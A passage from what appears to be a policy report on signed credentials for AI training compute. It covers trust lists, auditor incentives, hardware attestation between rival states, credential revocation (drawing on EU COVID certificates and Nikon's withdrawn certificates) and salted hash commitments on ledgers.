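The developer can attach the list to its credential, so the regulator doesn't have to download it and the accreditation body doesn't learn who is checking. The regulator can still insist on a newer copy.

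The search always ends at somebody the regulator had already decided to trust. The regulator still has to make that decision, though the specification makes it easier to apply. Anyone from a government to a single individual can publish a list, and the specification expects lists to overlap and compete. It also warns that the first popular list could become a gatekeeper. For example, an association of cloud companies that ran the main list of compute certifiers might refuse to add an auditor known for being strict.

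In the September 2026 draft, a list can say what each entity may do, in a field called `recognizedTo`, but the search above checks only whether the issuer appears on the list. Suppose a national authority recognises Larkfield to certify chip-hours. Larkfield then publishes its own list, which includes a subsidiary, and the subsidiary signs a FLOP total. The regulator's program would trace the chain from the subsidiary through Larkfield to the authority and report success, although the authority never authorised Larkfield to appoint anybody. A second search procedure, which starts from the issuer's DID, checks the permitted action, but only for the issuer at the bottom of the chain. Until the procedure improves, a regulator could protect itself by accepting only issuers that an authority it knows has listed directly.

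Some of the draft's examples also resemble Halpin's sample credential. In one, a list of universities names `learning-commission.example` as its issuer, but the signature refers to a key belonging to `accreditor.example`. A verifier should reject the list unless the DID document of `learning-commission.example` authorises that key.

W3C's Technical Architecture Group raised a related problem when it reviewed the specification. Its *WG New Spec* (2026) records the complaint that the text mixes up two statements an authority might make: that an organisation is legitimate, and that it is authorised to do a particular thing. Larkfield's presence on a government list might mean only that it is a registered company. The EU's gateway avoided this ambiguity because every key on its list was for signing health certificates. Sporny, one of the draft's editors, agreed in November that the text needed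 fixing, and expected the specification to become a Candidate Recommendation in early December. The September draft is marked "not fit for production deployment".

### Identity anchors and conformity schemes

The UN Transparency Protocol focuses on the rules for audits. It defines a conformity scheme as a programme of audits or certification with published criteria. The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) runs a register of these schemes, and its *How to Register a Conformity Scheme* explains how owners can join. As in the similar process for registering a vocabulary, each version of the criteria has a fixed web address and there are automatic checks, which run daily for schemes. Once the owner has published a DID, UNECE signs a "digital identity anchor", a credential that verifiers can use to confirm that the DID belongs to the owner of a registered scheme.

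A standards body or regulator could register criteria for counting FLOP in this way. An auditor's credential could then link to the exact version the auditor applied, which would help when two auditors report different totals for the same run.

A verifier can learn little about a scheme's quality from its identity anchor. UNECE's software marks a scheme "conformant" when its files are complete and its links work. A scheme could earn that status even if it let auditors copy the developer's own FLOP figure, and a rigorous scheme would become "non-conformant" if its website went down for a day. The owner can also declare that its criteria meet a law or standard, but UNECE warns in its guide that such declarations are the owner's own and that the register does not endorse them. A regulator would still have to read the criteria before accepting credentials based on them.

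### Who could sign a compute credential

The table compares six possible issuers of a compute credential. Its judgements are inferences from the evidence in earlier sections, because no authority has appointed an issuer.

| Issuer | What it can observe | What it could gain from a false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its code, data and logs, and all its runs, wherever they took place | Fewer legal duties and an earlier release |
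| Cloud provider | Its customers' chips and hours, and often their power use and network traffic | A large customer's continued business |
| Chip maker | Whatever the chip can measure and sign | More sales, and protection for its investments in developers |
| Auditor | Whatever its contract lets it see | Another year's fee |
| National authority | Documents it can demand and sites it can enter | An advantage for domestic companies |
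| International body | Whatever a treaty lets it inspect | Little money, but perhaps peace with a powerful member |

The developer knows the most about a training run but usually has the strongest reason to understate its compute. Current rules rely on the developer's report anyway. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that none of the EU, the United States and Britain had an independent technical way to check reported figures. A developer's signed claim is more convincing when it goes against the developer's interests. If the developer certifies that Heron-1 passed 10^25 FLOP, the regulator has little reason to suspect exaggeration, though an investor might suspect it.

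A cloud provider could certify chip-hours with some confidence from the records it already keeps. It could also use software to classify the work on its machines. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that such software has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but its accuracy is unknown when customers deliberately disguise their work. The provider could therefore add to the credential that the work was probably training, but it should leave the FLOP total to an issuer with more information about the work.

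A chip maker vouches for the key in each chip but normally never sees the training run. NVIDIA's H100 has counters for FLOP, memory accesses and traffic between chips, but NVIDIA designed them for debugging and they are accessible through the chip's firmware. They are therefore weak evidence against an owner who wants to under-report compute use. The same paper cites one estimate that proper metering would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough data centres to have the new chips.

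One company can also hold several of these roles. Google designs AI chips, rents them out through its cloud business and uses them to train its own models. If Google trained Heron-1, the first three rows of the table would all describe Google, and its three signatures would give the regulator no more independent evidence than one.

A national authority can compel people to answer, which no other issuer in the table can do, except perhaps an international body backed by a strong treaty. But it has few staff and may have its own interests, as France and Germany showed when they asked for a higher EU threshold to spare local firms. It would probably do better to authorise other issuers than to certify every run itself. Health ministries took the same approach in 2021, when they left testing to laboratories.

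The most reliable arrangement would divide the claims according to what each party can see. The cloud provider would sign for the chip-hours, an auditor would sign for the FLOP total and describe its checks, and the national authority would sign the list of approved auditors and providers. A developer would then have to deceive or corrupt both the provider and the auditor to certify a false total that conflicted with the chip-hours. But in the 30-day run, utilisation rates of 40% and 50% both fit the provider's record, so a verifier would still depend heavily on the auditor for the FLOP total.

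### Auditors whom the developers hire

Six American companies are about to try outside auditing, although for a different purpose. Officials from President Trump's AI task force met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX on 3 December 2026, according to a Reuters story published in The Jerusalem Post as *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that they set January dates for control standards and board reviews. The auditors could therefore be under contract before they have standards to audit against. The accord is nonbinding, according to the Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

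The rules for auditors hired to monitor model safety also matter for certifying compute, even though these auditors may not need to count FLOP. A firm that already had access to a developer's systems would be an obvious candidate to certify the developer's compute use.

Two people in the auditing business have asked for such rules. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another auditor, argues that a credible market would also stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones. Both writers have a commercial interest. Desai, for example, runs Schellman, which offers accredited AI audits and would gain if the government required them. Their argument is still sound, because a developer that chooses and pays its own auditor will be tempted to pick a lenient one, and no signature format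 can reveal that it did.

Cankaya's paper for MIRI takes a rule from cryptography research that cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of detection, multiplied by the penalty, is greater than the gain. The paper applies this rule to states that want to break a treaty secretly, but it also applies to auditors. Suppose a firm earns €2 million a year from a developer and would lose the contract if it reported that Heron-1 had crossed the threshold. If a false report has a 10% chance of being discovered, the penalty must be more than €20 million to outweigh even one year's fee. If the regulator repeated half of all audits itself and always found the error, a penalty of just over €4 million would be enough.

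A regulator could also remove some of the temptation by choosing the auditor and having developers pay into a common fund. An accreditation body could test whether auditors know how to measure a training run, a rarer skill than checking a company's passwords and access controls. It could then publish the result as a recognised-entity credential. The accreditation body would first have to find people who could set the test, which would be harder than issuing the credential.

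### Rival states and one vendor's keys

A regulator that relies on hardware attestation has to assume that the chip maker protected its keys and built the chip as described. Researchers have compromised hardware attestation keys in commercial products, so this assumption can fail even when the vendor is honest.

Cankaya thinks rival states are unlikely to accept such an arrangement. If the United States and China agreed to limit AI training, China would have to believe that an American company could keep its chips and keys safe from American intelligence agencies and would refuse a secret order to help them. The United States would have the same doubts about a Chinese chip maker. Inspecting the chips wouldn't resolve these doubts, because sabotage can be almost impossible to find. In Cankaya's design, each government therefore trusts only chips that its own country made and assembled.

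MIRI's alternative is to use redundant network taps that check one another, like the computers in the evaluation room. Several simple devices from different supply chains would hash the same traffic and compare the results. Each government would rely on its own device, so they would not all have to trust the same one.

A W3C credential could carry an inspection result, although MIRI doesn't propose this. The inspected country, the country checking it and a third country would each sign the same credential, and a verifier would accept it only with all three signatures. The inspected country controls its own signature, so to pass off a false result it would have to subvert the other two. If it had an independent 5% chance of subverting each, it would have a 0.25% chance of subverting both. But the devices might share a design or a factory, and then a method that defeated one might also defeat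 the other.

This arrangement lets any signer block a result by refusing to agree. A signer could also leak one bit of information with each deliberate error, so Cankaya wants the parties to set a limit on errors in advance. The governments would still have to agree on a third country that both regard as neutral.

Human inspectors could replace some of the technology. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, another MIRI report, that physical access can often make up for technical methods that aren't ready. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in, whereas chips that reliably report their own location would need better protection against tampering. The inspectors' employer would also become a kind of trust root, but it could include people from both sides.

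### What a domestic regulator needs

A regulator dealing with ordinary companies can reasonably accept less assurance. Scher and Thiergart designed their report around the most capable states, and they call for separate work on domestic regulation, where the opponents are weaker. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also distinguishes between commercial companies, well-funded non-state groups and states. It argues that the right standard is tamper evidence, meaning that interference leaves traces, and compares this with the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency. For domestic rules and cooperative cloud companies, it suggests that even adapted versions of today's chip counters could be good enough in the near term.

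Much of a verifier's reason to believe a company's credential here comes from the law. If Larkfield signs a false record, a regulator can demand the original logs, question the engineers and impose a fine. A company that broke into its own chips to forge an attestation would also have to keep its staff quiet, perhaps for years. Few companies would take that risk to avoid a set of adversarial tests. A state protecting a secret military programme might take it, and could order its citizens not to talk.

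So the case against relying on a single vendor's keys is strong for a treaty and much weaker for a country regulating its own industry. The EU falls in between. The European Commission can fine American companies, but it would be relying on keys held by Intel and Nvidia, which are both subject to American law. Nvidia is also one of the six companies in the White House accord, and it trains its own AI models. For those models, its attestation key would support claims about its own conduct.

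The Commission could reduce this dependence without building MIRI's sealed rooms. It could require a European auditor's signature alongside the chip's, compare both with the electricity supplier's records, and keep the right to inspect the cluster when the three don't match. But if the cluster is in Texas, the Commission would need the owner's consent or the American government's help to inspect it.

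## Revoking a credential about a past training run

A regulator could accept Heron-1's credential in April and learn in November that somebody had stolen the auditor's signing key in February. The theft doesn't change what happened in the March training run, but the regulator no longer has a good reason to believe the FLOP total, because the thief could have signed it.

Somebody then has to warn every other verifier who relied on the credential. Weak revocation is another of the four weaknesses attributed to immunity passports, though Halpin's paper covers it only briefly. The health certificates that governments issued in 2021 are better evidence of the problem, because people with access to the issuing systems soon misused that access.

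### Expiry, suspension, revocation and correction

People often use "revocation" for several different actions. The table shows what each would mean for Heron-1's credential.

| Action | What the cloud company Larkfield does | A reason to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry | Nothing, because the credential already contains an end date | Larkfield planned a fresh review after two years |
| Suspension | Tells verifiers not to accept the credential for now | Somebody is investigating the audit |
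| Revocation of one credential | Cancels it permanently | It names the wrong model |
| Revocation of a signing key | Withdraws the public key, so every credential signed with it fails | A thief has the private key |
| Correction | Issues a new credential with the right figure and cancels the old one | Larkfield miscounted the chips |

Christian Paquin, who worked on the American SMART Health Cards, said that expiry is for events an issuer can plan and revocation is for surprises such as theft or error. His comment appears in *Revocation of VCI Credential*, an online discussion started by De Leon (2021). A laboratory result may be too old to act on, but the card that records it is still accurate. A FLOP total also stays accurate, so if Heron-1 took 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 2026, that figure will still be true in 2040.

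Revoking a credential also doesn't show whether the event took place. *Bitstring Status List v1.0* (Longley, Sporny and Steele, 2025), W3C's standard for publishing a credential's status, gives the example of a university degree. The university might revoke the digital credential because its signature is no longer secure, but the graduate still has the degree. Likewise, a "revoked" status on Heron-1's credential wouldn't mean that the run never happened or that the developer broke the law.

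### The valid certificate for Adolf Hitler

On 26 October 2021, several people reported finding a QR code online for an EU Digital COVID Certificate in the name of Adolf Hitler, born on 1 January 1900. Its signature was valid. Codes for Mickey Mouse and SpongeBob SquarePants were also circulating, and sellers offered certificates in any name for €300.

Two days later the European Commission told Threatpost (2021), a security news site, that countries' signing keys appeared to be safe, although many people had assumed that someone had stolen one. Someone with valid access to a national computer system, or someone misusing such access, had apparently produced the certificates. France and Poland opened investigations, and according to The Connexion's *France and Poland open probe into Hitler and Spongebob health passes*, the breach was thought to have begun in North Macedonia.

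The cause mattered because it determined what the authorities could withdraw. Educated Guesswork's *The EU vaccine passport compromise and how to (maybe) fix it*, a security blog's analysis from before the cause was clear, compares the two possibilities. If an intruder has misused the issuing system, its operators can shut it down and look for the bad certificates. How well they can do this depends on their records:

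- With a copy of every certificate the system signed, they can compare the copies with the vaccination records and block the ones that don't match.
- With only a list of the genuine certificates, they can find the others by elimination if the certificates have consecutive serial numbers.
- With only the dates of the intrusion, they can reject everything from that period, including some genuine certificates.

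A stolen key is much worse. The thief can sign any number of certificates on another computer, with any date, so the issuer can't list them all. The usual remedy is to withdraw the key and give every genuine holder a new certificate.

On 27 October 2021, EU member states agreed on the narrower course of blocking two fraudulent certificates. The next morning, Italy's official app still accepted a certificate in Adolf Hitler's name when Threatpost scanned it, and Germany's CovPass app accepted one too. The Netherlands blocked the code by updating its scanner app, according to The Brussels Times' *Dutch authorities investigate QR-code for 'Adolf Hitler'*. The EU's gateway didn't yet distribute lists of individual bad certificates, so a country could cancel a certificate at home while its neighbours still accepted it.

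### Shared revocation lists in the EU

Shared lists arrived six months later. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2022/483* (2022), adopted on 21 March, applied from 25 April. By then countries had issued more than 1.7 billion certificates. The Commission said that very few were fraudulent or mistaken, in a statement that appears in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU Digital COVID Certificate*. Several countries already had their own revocation systems, and the new one connected them:

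1. The country that issued a certificate revokes it, for example because of fraud, a mistake or a defective batch of vaccine.
2. It hashes the certificate's signature and keeps the first 128 bits of the hash.
3. It puts up to 1,000 of these hashes into a batch and signs it. Every certificate in a batch must have the same signing key, and every entry the same expiry date.
4. The gateway passes the batch to the other countries without changing it, and deletes it once it expires.

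No country could revoke another's certificates. Countries also didn't have to share their lists of revoked certificates, since under the decision they only "may" submit them. The lists left out the reasons for revocation to protect patients, but the issuing authority was supposed to tell the holder the reason where it could.

The gateway could delete old entries because the certificates expired. A regulator might need the status of Heron-1's credential for as long as anyone uses the model or builds on it, so its entry would have to stay online much longer.

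### SMART Health Cards

SMART Health Cards at first had no standard way to revoke a single card. When De Leon asked for one in May 2021, Josh Mandel, another developer, replied that this hadn't been a design goal. An issuer could only withdraw its signing key. Version 1.2.0 added revocation of individual cards, according to SMART Health Cards' *Changelog*, and the project's testing tools supported it from 10 December (Paquin (2021), in *dev tools update*).

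The *Health Cards Specification* from HL7, a health data standards organisation, describes the method. Each card can carry a short identifier that means nothing to a verifier. For each of its signing keys, the issuer publishes a list of revoked identifiers and a counter that goes up whenever the list changes. The verifier's app downloads the list again only if the counter has changed. An entry can include a time, so that the app rejects only cards issued before that time. An issuer that used one identifier for all of a patient's cards could therefore cancel the old ones without affecting a replacement.

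When an issuer retires a key normally, it destroys the private key but leaves the public key online so that old cards still work. If somebody steals the private key, the issuer must remove the public key immediately. Verifiers will then reject every card signed with that key, and HL7's *Frequently Asked Questions* tells the issuer to help genuine users get new cards.

HL7 asks issuers to create a new key at least once a year, which limits the damage from a stolen key. Larkfield could limit it further by creating a new key every month. If it signed 36 compute credentials a year with one key, a theft would put all 36 in doubt. With monthly keys, a theft would affect about three.

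The FAQ also says that keys and revocation lists must stay public "forever" because the cards have no expiry dates, though version 1.2.1 added an optional one. If Larkfield closed in 2030 and its website disappeared, a regulator could not look up the status of a model from 2026. Before accepting Larkfield as an issuer, the regulator should find out who would take over its lists.

### One bit per credential

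W3C's Bitstring Status List became a standard on 15 May 2025. It would work for Heron-1 as follows:

1. Larkfield creates a string of at least 131,072 bits, all set to 0. This takes up 16 kilobytes.
2. It picks an unused position at random, say 40,217. It writes this index into Heron-1's credential, along with the list's web address and the word "revocation", and then signs the credential.
3. To revoke the credential later, Larkfield changes bit 40,217 from 0 to 1.
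4. It compresses the string. If only a few bits are 1, the result is tiny, and W3C's illustration shows a list of 135 bytes.
5. It puts the compressed list into a second credential, signs that and publishes it.
6. The regulator's program obtains the list and checks its signature and purpose. It expands the list, confirms that it is long enough and reads bit 40,217.

The regulator should keep a copy of the list and reuse it, because each download could tell Larkfield that somebody is checking a credential. The list can specify how long to wait before fetching a new copy. If the wait is a day, the regulator might accept a credential up to a day after Larkfield revoked it. That delay is a problem for a border guard, but a regulator that takes weeks to decide can download the list again before announcing its decision.

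The developer can also supply the list with its credential, so the regulator needn't contact Larkfield. But a developer that knew its credential had been revoked would have a reason to attach an older list from before the revocation, so the regulator should insist on a recent one.

### Hiding among five developers

The list's minimum length is meant to protect privacy. If 100,000 people have credentials on the same list, a request for the list reveals almost nothing about which of them is showing a credential. An industry can set a different minimum number of entries, but the uncompressed list must still be at least 16 kilobytes.

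Unused positions on the list don't make it harder to guess whose credential was revoked. If Larkfield has certified five frontier developers, its list has five positions in use and 131,067 spare ones. When a bit changes, an outsider has a one-in-five chance of guessing whose credential it was. Each developer knows its own index, so the other four have a one-in-four chance. News that a regulator is visiting one of the five would probably reveal which developer it was.

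Longley and colleagues warn that small groups get less protection. Hardman quoted a June 2025 exchange on a W3C mailing list about two further problems. The first is that an issuer could publish a long list with only one active credential, a risk the standard already mentions. The second is that the credentials on a list might expire at very different times, which would shrink the group. Sporny agreed that the standard didn't cover the second problem. Adding decoys is also difficult, because fake entries that don't behave like real ones are easy to discount.

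Privacy matters less for AI developers than it did for patients. Once a model is on the market, there is a good case for telling everyone that its credential has been revoked. A developer has a stronger claim to secrecy about an unreleased model, so the issuer could share that credential's status only with regulators.

Revocation lists for compute credentials should also give reasons, unlike the EU's health lists, because a regulator would respond differently to a stolen key than to a false compute total. W3C's format allows this by letting an issuer use two bits per credential instead of one, which is enough for four messages, such as "no known problem", "key stolen", "figure corrected" and "audit under review". The issuer has to choose the messages when it issues the credential.

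### When the evidence fails after the run

No standard specifies what to withdraw when evidence about a finished training run fails, so the rules in the table are inferences from the health certificates and from the evidence in earlier sections.

| What failed | What to withdraw | From what date | What follows for models built on Heron-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief took a signing key | The key, and every credential that may have come from the thief | The earliest date the thief could have had it | They need a newly signed credential for Heron-1, probably with the same figure |
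| A chip had a security flaw | Claims that depend only on statements from the affected chips | The date the flawed version came into use | Claims about Heron-1's data or starting weights need other evidence |
| The issuer miscounted | The wrong total | The date of the original credential | Their developers must recalculate cumulative compute |
| The auditor was dishonest | The auditor's authorisation, while its other credentials are under suspension | The earliest report in doubt | Their totals are provisional until a new audit |

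When a signing key is stolen, a verifier can keep accepting credentials dated before the theft only if somebody independent recorded when each credential first existed. Otherwise, the thief can backdate new credentials, for example by writing "1 January" on one signed in June.

Publishing a list of every genuine credential would be more practical for compute credentials than for health certificates, because there would be far fewer of them. *Educated Guesswork* considers publishing a hash of every genuine health certificate, so that apps could reject everything else. At 16 bytes each, the hashes for Poland's nearly 40 million people would take up about 640 megabytes, far too much to send to every phone. Hashes for 500 compute credentials would take up 8,000 bytes. Larkfield could publish each hash when it signed the credential, and the regulator could keep its own copy of the list. If someone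 stole Larkfield's signing key, the regulator would accept only credentials whose hashes were on its copy before the theft.

Alkhraishi and colleagues describe a similar specification that W3C is developing, called Forgery Defense, in which issuers publish an indexed list of compact fingerprints of their credentials. It is meant for credentials already in circulation whose keys may later fail, for instance because of advances in quantum computing.

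An issuer that has miscounted should revoke the old credential as well as issue a new one. W3C's `refresh` status indicates that a newer version exists but leaves the old one valid, so a developer could keep presenting the lower figure. The correction should apply from the start, since the first figure was never true. If the correct total for Heron-1 turned out to be 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, its developer would be months past the EU's two-week deadline for notifying the Commission. A regulator might reasonably treat an honest miscount more leniently than a hidden one.

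If an auditor falsified one report out of thirty, most of the other 29 may be correct, and revoking them all would punish developers who did nothing wrong. Suspension is better because the issuer can reverse it after a second audit. Larkfield's record of the chip-hours would still stand if it was in a separate credential, which is a practical reason to divide the claims among several issuers. Suzuki and Abe note more generally that a verifier who has written down its trust assumptions can tell which one to revise when something goes wrong.

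### Nikon's withdrawn certificates

Nikon had to deal with a failure in a hardware-backed system in 2025. On 27 August, it announced firmware version 2.00 for its Z6III camera, which introduced the Nikon Authenticity Service (Nikon, 2025). The service lets the camera attach a signed record of a photo's origin in C2PA's format. According to Nikon's manual, an outside vendor issues the digital certificate behind the signature, and the owner loads it into the camera.

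The photographer Adam Horshack then found a serious flaw. Nikon confirmed the problem and suspended the service in a notice reproduced in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025). In a later notice to customers, which Horshack shared with the photography site PetaPixel, Nikon dated the confirmation to 4 September and said it would invalidate every certificate issued between the launch and the suspension. Photographers can no longer use the records on the affected images as proof of origin (PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025)).

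Nikon withdrew the certificates back to the launch date, without waiting for evidence that anyone had misused a particular one. This was the right choice, because the signatures could no longer separate reliable records from unreliable ones. But it also removed the proof from honest photographers' pictures, which they could not retake with a repaired camera.

A developer would be in the same position if researchers found a flaw in the chips that attested Heron-1's training. The chips can't attest the March run a second time. The developer could repeat the whole run, which would be very expensive, or look for other evidence. Rental records would still support the claim about chip-hours. If the developer had kept enough saved weights and hashes, an auditor could re-run samples of the training. Without them, there might be no way to restore the claim about which data the run used.

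Nikon was lucky that the service had been running for little more than a week. A flaw in a popular AI chip might stay hidden for two years and affect every large model trained in that period. Regulators would then need to decide quickly which models to re-examine first.

Revoking a certificate also works only if verifiers check for revocation. Nikon switched off its own checking service for all its cameras, but heise online's *Photo news* reported that other websites were still accepting affected images. The EU had the same problem in 2021, when Italian and German apps accepted certificates that member states had agreed to block. A regulator should therefore test whether the software it approves rejects revoked credentials, perhaps with a sample credential revoked for the test.

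### Models built on Heron-1

Revoking Heron-1's credential does not change its weights. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) treats a trained model's identity as stable until somebody retrains it, and gives a hash of the weights as a typical way to record it. Companies that have already downloaded and modified Heron-1 will still have working models, but will lose the evidence for part of those models' history.

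Software can follow the links from each model to its ancestors and find any whose credential has been revoked, but rejecting every model with such an ancestor would be too crude. Suppose another company fine-tuned Heron-1 with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP and has a sound credential for that work. That figure is still correct if Heron-1's credential is revoked. The software should keep it, mark Heron-1's compute as unknown, and warn the regulator that the total is incomplete.

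Correcting one model's compute figure can push a model built from it over a regulatory threshold. Suppose Heron-1's developer merged it with a model that took 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, for a total of 9.8 × 10^24. If a recount raises Heron-1's figure from 8.3 to 8.7 × 10^24, Heron-1 stays below the EU's threshold, but the merged model's total rises to 1.02 × 10^25, which is above it.

A downward correction can also cause trouble, because it lowers the one-third limit for companies that modify the model. If Heron-1's correct total is 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP, the limit drops from about 2.8 × 10^24 to 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, and the company that used 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP is over it.

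Losing the figure would be worse, because companies that can't estimate it have to use the Commission's much lower fixed limit. A company that had spent 10^24 FLOP on a modification, well within the limit at the time, would then be at about 30 times the fixed limit. Regulators should protect companies that relied on a credential in good faith while it was valid, at least until the issuer can replace it.

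### Who may revoke

The EU let only the issuing country revoke a certificate. W3C's standard is more flexible because it allows one organisation to sign the credential and another to sign the status list.

Giving this power to Larkfield alone would be risky if it also trains AI models. It could revoke Heron-1's credential the day before releasing a rival model. Verification software around the world would reject the credential, and customers might cancel their orders before anyone had looked at the reason. Larkfield could also abuse the power by leaving a credential in place, for instance if it found an error but didn't want to upset a large customer.

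An appeal would come too late to prevent the first kind of damage. W3C's rules also make revocation irreversible, so even if the developer won, Larkfield couldn't change the bit back to 0 and would have to issue a new credential. In most disputes, an issuer should therefore suspend the credential first, because a suspension can be reversed.

W3C's format lets one credential point to two lists, which could usefully divide power. Larkfield could sign the suspension list, and the national authority could sign the revocation list. Larkfield could suspend a credential at once but would have to give a reason, and the suspension might end automatically after 14 days unless the authority extended it. The developer could present its evidence in the meantime. The authority could also revoke a credential that Larkfield wanted to protect.

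A stolen key would have to be an exception. Larkfield should withdraw it immediately, without waiting for approval, because the thief could keep signing credentials during the delay. Developers could appeal afterwards if Larkfield refused to replace their genuine credentials.

The two sides in an appeal might disagree about dates, such as when a credential was suspended. W3C's standard optionally lets a verifier request a status list as it stood on an earlier date, but the list's publisher supplies the old copy. If Larkfield suspended Heron-1's credential on 10 June, it could later produce a signed list that put the suspension on 1 June, before the developer announced its release. An independent timestamp on each version of the list would expose the change, because no outside record from 1 June would match Larkfield's later list.

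## Blockchains, timestamps and confidential data

Larkfield could backdate a suspension because it supplies the only copies of its old status lists. To prevent this, somebody else has to record when each version first existed. Several designers of immunity passports proposed using a blockchain for this, which is a list of records that many computers copy and extend together. Each block of records contains a hash of the block before it, so changing an old record would change every later hash. Reliance on blockchains is the last of the four weaknesses attributed to the passports, and two of the proposed systems for checking AI training also depend on a public ledger.

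### What a ledger can establish

Suppose Larkfield puts the hash of Heron-1's credential on a public ledger on 2 April 2026. Anyone who later receives the credential can confirm that it existed by that date and that its entry came before one from 3 April. A regulator in Brussels and a customer in Tokyo can also check that they have the same version.

The ledger gives only the latest date on which the credential could have been written, since Larkfield could have written it in January and waited to record it. To show that the credential is no older than 1 April, Larkfield would have to include in it a value that nobody could have known earlier, such as a random number that the regulator published that morning.

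The ledger also can't show that the FLOP total is right. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) rejects the idea that putting a model's history on a blockchain makes the model trustworthy. A record of where the training data came from doesn't prove what the data contained. Even someone who knew exactly what the data contained couldn't predict the model's behavior from that alone, because the training procedure and the computing environment also affect it.

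A dishonest developer could exploit even an accurate timestamp by registering hashes of ten different FLOP limits before training, then revealing whichever one suits it afterwards. If the regulator accepts only entries signed under one known identity, the regulator will see all ten hashes and can ask about the other nine.

### Who keeps the record

Anyone can run a computer that helps add blocks to a public blockchain such as Bitcoin, but only approved organisations can do so on a permissioned ledger. Sovrin is permissioned, as was the ledger behind the Open University's antibody-test app. A transparency log is simpler. One operator adds entries and publishes signed summaries that outsiders can use to detect changes.

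| Record | Who adds entries | What discourages rewriting | Who could still cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public blockchain | Anyone who joins the network | The cost of overpowering the other participants | A group that controls most of the network |
| Permissioned ledger | Approved organisations | The need for enough of them to agree | Enough of them acting together |
| Transparency log | One operator | Outsiders who compare its signed summaries | The operator, until somebody compares them |

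### Halpin's objection to the passport ledgers

Halpin objects mainly to permissioned ledgers. When a verifier looks up a DID on Sovrin, it gets a document from one of several copies of the ledger kept by known organisations. Halpin considers this equivalent to a replicated public database, and sees no technical reason beyond availability to prefer it to a database run by one trusted third party. On some permissioned ledgers, an approved member can add a block alone. The DID document may also direct the verifier to an ordinary server that holds the personal data, so the ledger adds a step without removing anyone the verifier has to trust.

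Halpin would prefer the credential to include a way to contact the issuer directly. That would reveal less information to the public, but the issuer would learn who was checking the credential and when. A patient might mind this more than an AI developer.

Eisenstadt and colleagues, who designed the antibody-test app, didn't claim to have removed the need for trust. They wanted a group of known operators, to avoid having a single point of failure or a single owner of the hashes. They expected hospitals, universities and a pharmacy to join, and thought that a fully public blockchain might put people off. They also considered the usual ways of distributing public keys costly and highly centralised.

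Availability is a weak reason for a blockchain, because the EU's apps stored the keys on the phone and worked offline. A better reason is to avoid depending on a single registry. If Larkfield ran the only registry of compute credentials, it could refuse entries from a rival. Halpin accepts in a footnote that resistance to censorship would be a plausible reason to use a blockchain, but doubts that immunity passports needed it, and adds that a decentralised system for keys can resist censorship without a blockchain. A domestic regulator could order Larkfield to accept the entries. Rival governments have no such authority over each other, so the argument is stronger for a treaty.

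None of this is a reason to reject DIDs altogether, because they don't all need a blockchain. The two methods in Halpin's sample credential, `did:web` and `did:key`, work without one, and Eisenstadt and colleagues wrote that the registry of keys was "typically (but not necessarily)" on a blockchain.

### Guessing a hashed test result

The app's riskiest use of its ledger was storing a hash of each certificate. Eisenstadt and colleagues described the hashes as irreversible, and they argued in a later version of their paper that a hash would become meaningless once the patient deleted the certificate.

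Halpin shows that a credential's hash on a ledger can reveal the patient's test results. The sample credential contains a name, a birth date and yes-or-no results for two types of antibody, so an attacker who knows everything except the results has only four versions to try. The attacker hashes each one and looks for a match on the ledger. This dictionary attack still works after the patient deletes the certificate, because the hash remains.

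Eisenstadt and colleagues took their privacy principles from a Sovrin white paper, which advised against putting private data on a ledger even in hashed or encrypted form. They knowingly changed that principle to allow hashes.

The attack works only if the attacker can reproduce everything that went into the hash. In Halpin's summary of the design, the ledger holds a hash of the *signed* credential. If that hash covered the signature, the attack would fail unless the attacker had obtained the signature some other way, because an outsider can't compute the hospital's signature for each guess. Halpin doesn't discuss this defence, which would be fragile since signatures aren't meant to be secret and software may store or send them separately.

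### Guessing a training run

Compute figures have more possible values than test results, but still far too few for a plain hash to hide them. Suppose Larkfield publishes a plain hash of its record for Heron-1, and a competitor knows every field except the number of chips and the FLOP total.

The competitor knows that Larkfield has at most 100,000 chips and rents them in servers of eight, which leaves 12,500 possible chip counts. Larkfield rounds its totals to two significant figures. Between 1.0 × 10^23 and 9.9 × 10^25 there are 90 such values for each of three powers of ten, or 270 altogether. The number of combinations is

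12,500 × 270 = 3,375,000

At a million hashes a second, a modest speed for a laptop, trying them all takes less than four seconds. If the competitor also had to guess the starting date from a one-year range, the search would take about 20 minutes.

The remedy is a salt, a long random number that Larkfield adds to the record before hashing it:

commitment = H(salt ‖ record)

A salt of 128 bits has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. A competitor making a trillion guesses a second would need about 10^19 years to try them all for one version of the record. To check the commitment, the regulator needs both the record and the salt, which it hashes together to compare the result with the ledger.

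Larkfield needs a new salt for each record. If it used one salt for all its customers, anybody who learned the salt while checking one record could start guessing the others. It also has to keep each salt safe, because nobody can open the commitment without it. A developer with something to hide might lose the salt on purpose, so the regulator could require a sealed copy on the day of registration.

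Other data in the record can accidentally act as a salt. A hash of Heron-1's secret weights would be impossible to guess, but if the developer later released the weights, anyone could compute that hash and attack the old record. Halpin makes a similar point about photographs in immunity passports, which look random but are visible to every verifier. Halpin would prefer to encrypt the data with a temporary key and give out the decryption key when needed, but still sees a risk in leaving even encrypted sensitive data on a public ledger permanently.

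### What timing gives away

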